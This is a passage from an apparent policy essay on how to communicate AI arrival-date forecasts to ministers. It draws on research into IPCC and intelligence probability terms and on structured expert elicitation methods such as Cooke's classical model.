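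Evidence on whether prior beliefs affect readings is mixed. In the 2012 and 2014 studies, people who believed more strongly in climate change read climate forecasts as more probable. Budescu's team attributed this partly to motivated reasoning, or interpreting evidence to suit existing beliefs. The 2009 experiment found no consistent pattern. *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) also found that climate attitudes did not predict readings in two samples of nearly 200 people each. The effect is probably real but modest, since it appeared in the largest surveys and not in the smaller ones. None of these studies measured attitudes to AI, on which readers may hold equally firm views.

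### From reading to deciding

Most of these experiments asked people what a phrase meant, and few asked what they would do in response. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota asked 55 people from a university, mostly in their early twenties, to play landslide experts deciding whether to evacuate an area. Each made 48 decisions, based on forecasts that used either the IPCC's negative terms or positive phrases such as "a small probability".

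A correct evacuation earned 20 points and an unnecessary one lost 5. Staying cost 50 points if a landslide came and nothing if it didn't. If p is the probability of a landslide, the expected scores are

evacuate: 20p − 5(1 − p) = 25p − 5

stay: −50p

Evacuating is better when 25p − 5 is greater than −50p, where p is the probability of a landslide. This is true when p is above 1/15, or about 7%. Landslides that the forecast called "unlikely" happened 33% of the time, so players should have evacuated.

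Participants gave the positive and negative phrases similar probabilities before the game, but during it they evacuated more often after the positive ones. With positive phrases, they stayed through a landslide in 6% of decisions and evacuated unnecessarily in 31%. With negative phrases, the figures were 11% and 17%. Positive phrases thus led to more mistakes overall but higher scores, because staying through a landslide lowered the score more than evacuating unnecessarily.

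The result shows that two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead to different actions, so testing how readers interpret a phrase is a poor substitute for testing what they decide. It doesn't show that positive phrases are better for AI. If evacuating had taken 40 points off the score instead of 5, the extra caution would have lowered the students' scores. A minister also can't learn from dozens of rounds of feedback, as the students could, because a milestone arrives only once.

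The experiments provide even less evidence about dates. In the studies described here, readers assigned probabilities to stated events and were never asked to turn a forecast into a year. These studies therefore don't test Ord's claim that people hear a median of four years as "three to five". An experiment could test how readers interpret dates by giving them a forecast such as "70% likely between 2028 and 2060", then asking which year they would plan for and when they would start calling the forecast wrong.

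### When a language model reads the report first

Many people now ask a language model to summarise long reports, and the summary may drop a confidence rating or replace "likely" with "expected to". An early test of how well models handle these ratings used ClimateX, a 2023 dataset by Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth. They took 8,094 statements from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment reports and asked language models to supply the confidence ratings that the IPCC authors had given. The best result was 47% correct, and the models overstated confidence in statements rated low or medium.

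But ClimateX tested whether models could guess a missing rating, which is a different task from preserving a stated one. A 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee came closer to testing preservation. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most models made broader claims than the originals, even when the instructions asked for accuracy, and the odds of an overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high as in summaries written by people. The study covered general scientific claims rather than IPCC terms, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

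A direct test for AI forecasts would ask current models to summarize a finding that includes a milestone, a date, a probability, a confidence rating and a condition, then count how many of the five appear in the summary. The bracketed numbers are especially important to check, because a model that kept "likely" but cut "(66–100%)" would leave its user with words alone, the format that readers understood worst in Wintle and colleagues' experiment.

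## How officials and intelligence analysts misread probability words

Most of the readers in those experiments were students or members of the public. A minister will usually hear about AI arrival dates from an official who has read a report by analysts, and each of these people can attach a different probability to the same word. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem since the early 1950s. Their work also resembles an AI panel's in that the evidence is often thin, the outcome may depend on decisions nobody has made yet, and policymakers want an answer anyway.

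### "A serious possibility"

In a March 1951 estimate, US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which supervised the drafting. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled that a few days after the estimate was finished, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds.

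Kent then put the question to the rest of the Board. One member had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the others were in between. They had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed. Members of an AI panel could likewise sign a sentence about 2030 that says "serious possibility", even if one of them put the chance at 20% and another at 80%. If they first gave their estimates privately, as the IPCC's guidance recommends, they would discover the disagreement before publication.

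Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, drew up a table of odds. Their first version had 11 phrases, which made finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The second had five: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. The IPCC has a similar rule against giving probabilities without enough evidence. Kent conceded, though, that people also use "possible" to mean a low probability.

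Kent also noticed a problem with lower probabilities. An analyst who describes a 30% chance of an important event as "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than intended, and should use a longer description. The same applies to Kokotajlo's earlier 27% estimate for top-expert AI.

Policymakers rarely let Kent's colleagues decline to estimate. If analysts said a figure was unknowable, officials threatened to ask people who knew less. The analysts sometimes responded by labelling their figures "assumptions for planning" instead of estimates. On one set of tables they overprinted a warning in red, in case someone separated the tables from the text. An AI panel that followed the IPCC's rules and gave no date would probably face the same pressure. Offering a date labelled as an "assumption for planning" would be an honest way to give ministers something to plan with.

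Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean favourable odds and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. The report's author, General David Gray, said he had expected people to understand "not too good", but he gave this explanation long after the failure. Kennedy might also have gone ahead at 30%, so the episode is better evidence that the phrase hid the chiefs' doubts than that a number would have stopped the invasion.

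Analysts used numbers before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60%, while other analysts settled on 40%. President Obama afterwards called it "a 55-45 situation". The numbers showed the kind of disagreement that "serious possibility" had hidden, but the president still had to decide what to do about it, as would a minister who hears Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures.

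### One word, several numbers

US and UK intelligence now have official scales much like Kent's. The US scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the UK scale, called the Probability Yardstick. Both scales divide the range of probabilities into seven parts. The IPCC also uses several of their terms, but assigns them different probabilities.

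| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely (UK: highly unlikely) | 0–10% | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Very likely (UK: highly likely) | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% |

A US intelligence analyst would call an 85% chance "very likely", but an IPCC author would call it only "likely". The differences are greatest near the middle of the scale. If a milestone had a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, the US analyst would call it "unlikely", a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", and the IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". A minister who received all three reports could easily think that the experts disagreed.

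The intelligence scales are better than the IPCC's for early arrival dates, because their ranges don't overlap. On the US scale, "unlikely" covers a 27% chance but not a 2% chance, which is labelled "almost no chance". The British scale has gaps between its ranges, presumably because analysts round to the nearest 5%, and it has no term for exactly 50%.

The US rules also forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. IPCC authors routinely combine them. The survey by Kause and colleagues suggests that the confusion is real, but separating the two doesn't help if analysts leave one out. Friedman, Baker and colleagues give the example of the US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which included a scale of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence"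 that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought this less probable or just thought the evidence weaker.

According to the National Intelligence University, the US standards never defined the confidence levels, and agencies apply them inconsistently. British analysts rate confidence by the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They may also use confidence to explain how easily a judgment could change, which amounts to reporting its resilience. An AI panel could usefully report resilience too.

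In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, a recent paper from the Methodology Lab of Germany's BND, Jackisch (2026) proposes including confidence in the probability itself. The analyst starts from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, and then makes a separate estimate based on the particular case. The more confident the analyst is in that estimate, the closer the final figure moves to it. In a simple version with invented numbers, an analyst with a base rate of 10%, a personal estimate of 50% and middling confidence would report 30%. This gives policymakers a single number, but Jackisch has yet to test the method. It would also be hard to apply to AI arrival dates, because forecasters would first have to agree on which past events are similar.

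### Climate negotiators in Paris

The closest thing to a test of IPCC-style forecasts on their intended audience took place at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) interviewed 217 policymakers there, including 104 negotiators, eight of whom led their delegations.

Each participant first gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100, assuming that countries kept their emissions pledges. Only 18% gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest. They then showed participants one possible path for emissions after 2030 and the warming that 30 climate models projected for it, and asked for the four probabilities again.

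About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' figures almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% didn't change their answers. On average, the second answers stayed closer to the first answers (a distance of 0.21) than to the models' figures (0.32), on a scale where zero means that two sets of probabilities are identical.

Bosetti and colleagues consider it rational for participants to adopt the models' figures unless they are climate scientists or have private information about the models. This seems too strong, because thirty models can share the same mistake, and a policymaker who suspects they do has good reason to keep a wider range.

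Distrust of models is a less obvious explanation for why negotiators ended further from the models' figures than other policymakers at the same conference. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their countries' positions. Participants who were more confident in their first answers also tended to stay further from the models. Some participants may have let doubts about the emissions path affect their answers when they should have taken the path as given.

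The researchers also compared three charts. The first showed the models' average and the range that covered 90% of them, the second added the models outside that range, and the third showed a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model were more likely to move towards the models' figures. The advantage was not statistically significant on other measures, such as the overall distance, so the result only modestly supports showing ministers each forecaster's dates.

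The experiment tested charts, and its answer sheet paired the IPCC's terms with numbers, so the results can't show whether negotiators misread "likely" when they see it without a number.

### The fear of false precision

The UK government says its analysts use words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and readers might take a figure such as 55% as more precise than it is. US officials have said much the same. According to the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main publications in 1976. By 2015, the agency stated in its guidance that it did not condone them.

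In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) drew testable predictions from the fear that numbers make weak evidence look rigorous. If that fear is right, officials who see numbers should be more willing to take risks and less willing to wait for better information.

The researchers recruited 407 national security officials from two advanced military education programmes. Most were US officers, typically lieutenant colonels and colonels, and the rest included foreign officers and civilian officials. In the first programme, 208 people read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some saw the chances in words and others in percentages. In the second programme, 199 people judged only the hostage rescue. Everyone rated their support for acting and for waiting on a seven-point scale.

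The results contradicted both predictions. In the first programme, numbers made almost no difference to overall support for acting. In the second, average support for the rescue was lower with numbers (4.52) than with words (5.33), and average support for waiting was higher with numbers (4.11) than with words (3.14).

However, the numbers may have implied a higher risk than the words did. The researchers converted each term to roughly the middle of its range on an older US scale, so a raid that was "unlikely" to harm civilians became one with a 35% chance of harming them. A review cited elsewhere in the paper found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, so officials who saw the word may have imagined less than half the risk that the others were given. If so, the numbers made officials more cautious by correcting a misreading, which would still be a good reason to use them.

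Both versions of the proposal also stressed that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information, so the experiment does not show whether numbers without such a warning would look too authoritative. A panel that prints "40%" should print a similar warning beside it.

### What analysts lose by rounding

Numbers did cause trouble when officials had to produce the estimates themselves. The 208 officials in the first programme also answered 35 questions about foreign affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. They used either percentages or seven probability terms. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser scored the answers with the Brier score,

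(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used probability terms, mainly because they chose extreme probabilities more often. The size of the gap depends on which numbers are assigned to the terms, and other reasonable choices reduced it to 6 or 8%. Officials who were more accurate than the median showed no reliable difference. Probability terms therefore seem to restrain poor forecasters more than good ones, and a panel could get much of the benefit by choosing and training its members well.

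Other studies disagree about how overconfident these professionals are. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports were well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found overconfidence, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The results may differ because analysts who write a report have time to think and colleagues to check their work, while people answering a survey usually have neither. An AI panel would work more like the Canadian analysts, though it would have far fewer past outcomes to learn from.

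The main argument for using numbers is that words convey less information. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, doubted that much was lost, and asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance other than greater conviction. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers predicted world events between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the verbal category it fell into, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. The project called the most accurate 2% of participants in each year "superforecasters".

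| Categories used for rounding | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ranges of the current US scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three ranges, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two ranges, as when analysts write only "we judge" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7% raises the score to 0.0049, which is about twelve times as high but still very good.

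For most forecasters, the current US scale loses almost nothing. These results are therefore a weak argument against a well-designed set of seven terms, but a strong one against replacing those terms with three confidence levels, as the agencies did in the assessment of Russian interference. The results also count against Lowenthal's view, at least for skilled forecasters, because the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability, enough to make 60% and 70% different forecasts.

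Rounding is only part of the cost of using words, because the calculation assumes that every reader takes a term to mean its midpoint. Suppose that the right probability is p and a reader believes q. The reader's expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

If an event has a 90% chance of happening, a reader who uses that probability has an expected Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A US analyst would call the event "very likely", a term whose range has a midpoint of 87.5%. A reader who took the term to mean 87.5% would add only 0.0006 to the score, while one who took it to mean 70% would add 0.04, making the score 44% worse. Many participants in Budescu's research read it as 70%, but they were members of the public reading IPCC sentences, so the effect could be smaller for officials. Even so, misreading is probably a bigger problem for analysts than rounding.

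Friedman, Baker and colleagues didn't test the IPCC's scale. Its narrow terms for probabilities near 0 and 100% would preserve some of the precision that superforecasters lost on other scales, but the scale would probably lose more in the middle, where one term covers everything from 33 to 66%. Many forecasts of AI by the early 2030s fall in or near that range.

The tournament covered elections and nuclear tests, and its forecasts were made only 76 days ahead on average. Precision was worth keeping at every time horizon in the data, but none was close to the decades that AI forecasts cover. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can forecast AI precisely enough to make "a 40% chance of AI by 2040" more informative than "somewhere between 25 and 50%".

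### Why many analysts still prefer words

One argument for words comes from psychology. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, argues that people base decisions more on the gist of a message than on its exact content. A minister who reads "27% by the end of 2028" may remember only that AI could come soon, or only that it probably won't, and the two would lead to different policies. If Broniatowski is right, a bare number leaves readers to find their own gist. But words can also convey the wrong gist, as "a fair chance" did to Kennedy. The argument is a reason to add a plain sentence about what the number means for the decision, but not to leave the number out.

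A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief calls the official US framework "restrictive and cumbersome" and estimates that only a tiny percentage of thousands of assessments used it. Analysts often give their best advice in an email or a phone call, without consulting a table of terms. This is a fair complaint about a scale with fixed terms but hardly one against numbers, since "about 30%" is as quick to say as "unlikely".

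Kent divided his colleagues into "mathematicians", who wanted defined odds, and "poets", who thought such definitions gave language a false precision. He conceded one point to the poets, that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully chosen probability. In the 2017 experiment, people who saw percentages felt slightly more confident about their decisions than people who saw words, though the difference could be due to chance. This is some evidence that the numbers didn't confuse them, since confusion should have lowered their confidence.

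Vagueness also protects the author, which is a less respectable reason for it. An analyst who wrote "serious possibility" can claim to have been right whether or not the invasion came. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser describe this as a common explanation for why analysts prefer words to numbers. It applies especially to AI companies, whose leaders can say that AGI "could well" arrive within a few years without having to admit a mistake if it doesn't.

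Agencies that insist on probability words can at least define them better. Ho and colleagues built scales from everyday usage, including some for intelligence, and people understood those intelligence scales better than the official US and UK scales of the time. The British government says academic research informed the current Yardstick, and it tells analysts to explain any other probability wording they use.

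### Whether officials read like everyone else

Few researchers have asked officials what probability words mean to them. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an early survey, Wark asked intelligence analysts and policy officers to attach odds to common phrases. They largely agreed about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but disagreed widely about many other phrases. This is direct evidence that officials misread one another, but it dates from Kent's time, before the modern scales. The claim that today's ministers would take the IPCC's "very likely" to mean 70% is an inference from studies of the public.

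The 2017 experiments make that inference more plausible. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave the same tasks to about 3,000 members of the US public. The officials estimated probabilities more accurately, and 98% of them did better than random guessing, compared with 81% of the public. But the two groups responded similarly to words and numbers. Expertise in foreign affairs apparently doesn't give people a special understanding of probability terms.

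Bosetti and colleagues repeated the Paris study with 113 European business students who were preparing to play negotiators in a simulated climate conference. The students began with beliefs about warming similar to those of the real policymakers, but moved closer to the models' figures. They also responded in much the same way to all three charts, which the policymakers did not. Results from the public are therefore most likely to hold for officials when the question is what a phrase means, and least likely when officials have a position to defend. Ministers who have publicly promised or dismissed an AI boom have such a position, so a panel that tested its charts only on students could miss what would persuade them.

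## Structured expert elicitation and its test record

Most of an AI panel's probabilities for arrival dates will come from human judgment, because there is no long record of similar arrivals to calculate them from. Structured expert elicitation gathers and combines such judgments by set rules. Some versions also test the experts, so a minister could assess them by their test results rather than their job titles.

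### How elicitation differs from a survey

A survey puts the same questions to many people and reports the spread of their answers. Respondents may spend only a few minutes on each question, interpret it differently from one another, and leave no record of their reasons. An elicitation usually involves fewer people, who do far more work. The organisers define each quantity precisely, train the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities, and record their reasoning. They also choose a rule for combining the answers, and some score the experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn.

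Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, warns that elicitation is neither cheap nor easy. It should build on the best available research, and organisers should use it only when that research won't provide enough knowledge for a timely decision. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on the same paper, Morgan adds that elicitation is no substitute for "doing the needed science". The paper also says that some topics have no experts who can make informed predictions. AI arrival dates may be one of those topics. An engineer who builds AI systems knows a lot about how they work, but may know little about how quickly employers will adopt them or whether governments will intervene.

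*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the available methods and found that almost all the choices involved in running an elicitation have little empirical evidence behind them. It recommends putting subject knowledge ahead of statistical training when choosing experts, and asking them about things they might observe directly. "The year in which an AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI" comes closer to being directly observable than "the year of AGI".

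### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

In a Delphi study, experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Traditional Delphi studies often look for convergence, but experts may converge because they are tired of the exercise.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified Delphi method that doesn't require consensus. Each expert studies the background material and makes a private estimate with written reasons. The experts then discuss the points they disagree on most and make a second estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

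Under IDEA, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess for each quantity, then state how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. The organisers then stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess for a milestone is 2035, with a range from 2029 to 2044 and 60% confidence. To get an 80% interval, the usual method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives 2027 to 2047. This is simple, but it assumes that the width of the interval grows in proportion to the confidence level, which is a poor assumption for a distribution with a long tail.

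In the Sheffield method, or SHELF, experts give individual judgments and then meet with a facilitator to agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might reasonably hold after hearing the discussion. For AI, a facilitator would find it very hard to get Kokotajlo and Erdil to agree on one distribution, and a minister would probably learn more from seeing both of theirs.

### Cooke's classical model

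The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. In the version described in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke 2016), each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

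Let pₖ be the expected share for interval k and sₖ the share of true answers that actually fell there. The gap between the two is the relative information

I(s; p) = Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

which is zero when the shares match exactly. For N seed questions, the calibration score is

C = Prob(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s; p)),

where χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. C is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near 1 means that the answers fit the expert's stated percentiles well. It does not mean that the expert is nearly always right.

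Here are two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | | |
| Expert A | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Expert B | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Expert A's ranges should have missed the true answer about once in ten questions but missed it six times. Expert B's missed twice, which could easily happen by chance. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer interval. An expert whose ranges contained all ten answers, with five on either side of the median, would still score 0.55.

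Because wide ranges cost so little here, Cooke adds an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers take the smallest range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. If rᵢₖ is the share of that range taken up by the expert's interval k on question i, the score is

Inf = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rᵢₖ).

Suppose Expert A's four intervals always take up 40, 10, 10 and 40% of the range, and Expert B's take up 30, 20, 20 and 30%. A's information score is 1.15 and B's is 0.55, so A is about twice as informative. The weight of each expert is then

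w = C × Inf if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

A's product is 0.002 and B's is 0.46, so A would get less than half of one percent of the total weight even without the cut-off α. Calibration nearly always dominates the product in this way. Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, and the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

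The cut-off removes an incentive to misreport, because experts then maximise their expected long-run weight only by stating percentiles they believe. The theory doesn't determine the value of α, so organisers usually try several and keep the one whose combined forecast scores best on the seed questions.

The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Averaging their dates instead is a mistake. Suppose one forecaster's 90% range for a milestone runs from 2027 to 2031 and another's from 2053 to 2069. Averaging the endpoints gives 2040 to 2050, but neither forecaster sees more than a 5% chance that the milestone will arrive in that period. Averaging the probabilities keeps both original ranges in the forecast. Colson and Cooke report that forecasts made by averaging percentiles failed a standard test of calibration in 18 of the 33 studies.

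### Whether performance weights help

The case for testing experts at all is strong. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in those 33 studies were statistically accurate. They had all been chosen as experts, so a panel picked on reputation alone would probably contain many people whose ranges are too narrow.

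Whether Cooke's weights improve on a simple average is more disputed. In an earlier set of 45 studies, performance weighting beat equal weighting 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used Cooke's own scoring formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights, which favored performance weighting.

Colson and Cooke dealt with the second problem by cross-validation. They used 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. For each study, they calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions, tested the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it doing better in at least 26 would be about 0.001.

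The advantage came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the simple averages, but their calibration scores were only about 75% as high. An engineer choosing between two designs may welcome that trade-off, but a minister who mainly fears being surprised by AI might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

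Earlier cross-validations gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found in 2008 that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found an advantage in a sample of 28 studies but none when they extended it to 40. These analyses removed one seed question at a time, and Cooke objects that this is biased against performance weights. For example, one expert might give a coin an 80% chance of heads and another might give it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The combined chance of tails then drops to 32%, and this forecast is scored against the tail that was removed.

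Cooke is right about that bias, but the small number of seed questions is a harder problem. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that ten questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. In Colson and Cooke's own results, weights based on only a few questions vary widely.

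Ten questions are enough to show that Expert A, who missed six, is a poor forecaster, but too few to rank two experts who missed one and two. The evidence therefore supports using seed questions to remove or heavily discount the worst forecasters, but gives much less support for fine distinctions among the others.

### Twenty-two experts on the ice sheets

The best-known climate example is *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019). It addresses the gap that caused trouble in 2007, when the IPCC left faster ice flow out of its sea-level range. For the study, 22 ice-sheet experts attended two-day workshops in the United States and Britain. The organisers included Cooke and Michael Oppenheimer, who had criticised the 2007 range.

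The experts gave percentiles for snow accumulation, surface runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They did this for two warming scenarios and four dates from 2050 to 2300. They also judged whether extremes would occur together, for example how likely very high runoff in Greenland would be if discharge there was very high. Accounting for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The experts typically needed six to eight hours to answer all the questions.

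Sixteen seed questions tested them. Only eight had a calibration score above 0.01, and the main results use those eight.

| Ice-sheet contribution to sea level by 2100 | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of 2°C | 26 cm | 12–53 cm | 81 cm |
| Warming of 5°C | 51 cm | 22–112 cm | 178 cm |

Adding the other causes of sea-level rise brought the 95th percentile for 5°C of warming to 2.38 metres. The ranges were also wider than those from a similar exercise in 2012, although scientists had learned a great deal in between. An AI panel should expect its ranges to widen too, since research can reveal ways for a forecast to go wrong that nobody had considered.

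The way these studies weighted experts would concern anyone planning an AI version. Bamber and colleagues chose the 0.01 cut-off to keep experts from both workshops; the best-scoring cut-off would have left two people. In a pilot with experts from the 2012 panel, using performance weights instead of equal ones nearly halved the average projected rise, from 62 to 34 cm, and changed the answer more than anything else did. Yet in Colson and Cooke's cross-validation of the 2012 panel, equal weights did slightly better on the held-out questions, so there was little evidence that the lower figure was the better one.

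The organisers also had to exclude the judgments of two participants, one who misunderstood the definition of the processes and one who misunderstood the baseline. They made these mistakes about physical quantities measured in millimetres, even after a briefing note and a group discussion. Experts would misunderstand an AI milestone at least as often, so organisers should ask each expert to restate the milestone before giving a date.

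### Where the IPCC put the results

*AR6 WGI Chapter 09*, the IPCC's 2021 chapter on oceans, ice and sea level, used these results but kept them separate from its main projection. Under very high emissions, processes that scientists understand with at least medium confidence would likely raise the sea by 0.6 to 1.0 metres by 2100. Adding the elicitation and a model of collapsing ice cliffs gave a low-confidence range of 0.6 to 1.6 metres. The top of that range matches the 83rd percentile of the projection based on the elicitation, so the judgments of eight people effectively set it.

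*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) explains how the IPCC authors built the two ranges. For each range, they took the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile across several probability distributions, so every distribution gives the range at least a 66% chance. They called the medium-confidence range "likely" but gave the low-confidence range no likelihood term.

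The IPCC also turned its projections into arrival dates. Under very high emissions, sea level is likely to pass one metre between about 2100 and 2150 if only the better-understood processes are counted. If the low-confidence processes are included, it could pass one metre by about 2080, with a 5th percentile of about 2070. A planner can see both the expected period and how much earlier the rise might come if the poorly understood processes prove important.

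An AI panel could copy this layout. Both forecasters would give at least an 80% chance that the Automated Coder arrives between the start of Kokotajlo's August interval and the end of Lifland's. But the IPCC could set its low-confidence range beside projections from tested physical models, and AI forecasters have no equivalent. A panel would have only the wide range to publish, and it should not present the narrower of two opinions as the better-understood part.

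### What could serve as seed questions for AI

A good seed question is close to the experts' subject, has a clear answer, and can't be answered from memory. The briefing for the ice-sheet workshops recommended asking about measurements due soon, or about unfamiliar combinations of past data. One earlier question asked how much mass Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in 2009/2010. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, then asked the experts about future ones.

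For AI, organisers could ask what score a company's next model will get on a named test, what share of firms an official survey will find using AI next quarter, or how much electricity data centres will use next year. To cover longer periods, they could ask about past technologies, such as how many years passed between the first sale of some industrial machine and its use in half of all factories.

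METR's November findings show both the value and the difficulty of such questions. In August, organisers could have asked how large a speed-up from AI those findings would imply. The AI Futures Project later inferred a figure above the 95th percentile of even its own most aggressive model, so that model's forecast would have counted as a miss. But a well-calibrated forecaster should miss in this way on one question in twenty, and the figure was an estimate that other forecasters could dispute.

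A bigger problem is that the answers to most AI questions would depend on the pace of AI progress. If progress suddenly accelerates, test scores, revenue and computing use may all exceed expectations, and Cooke's calibration score treats these as separate mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that a shared cause can make well-calibrated experts look badly calibrated. In simulations, a test that should wrongly reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three social-science studies with related seed questions, 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

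Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of seed questions has a remaining correlation of at least ρ, the effective number of questions stays below

3.68 / ρ.

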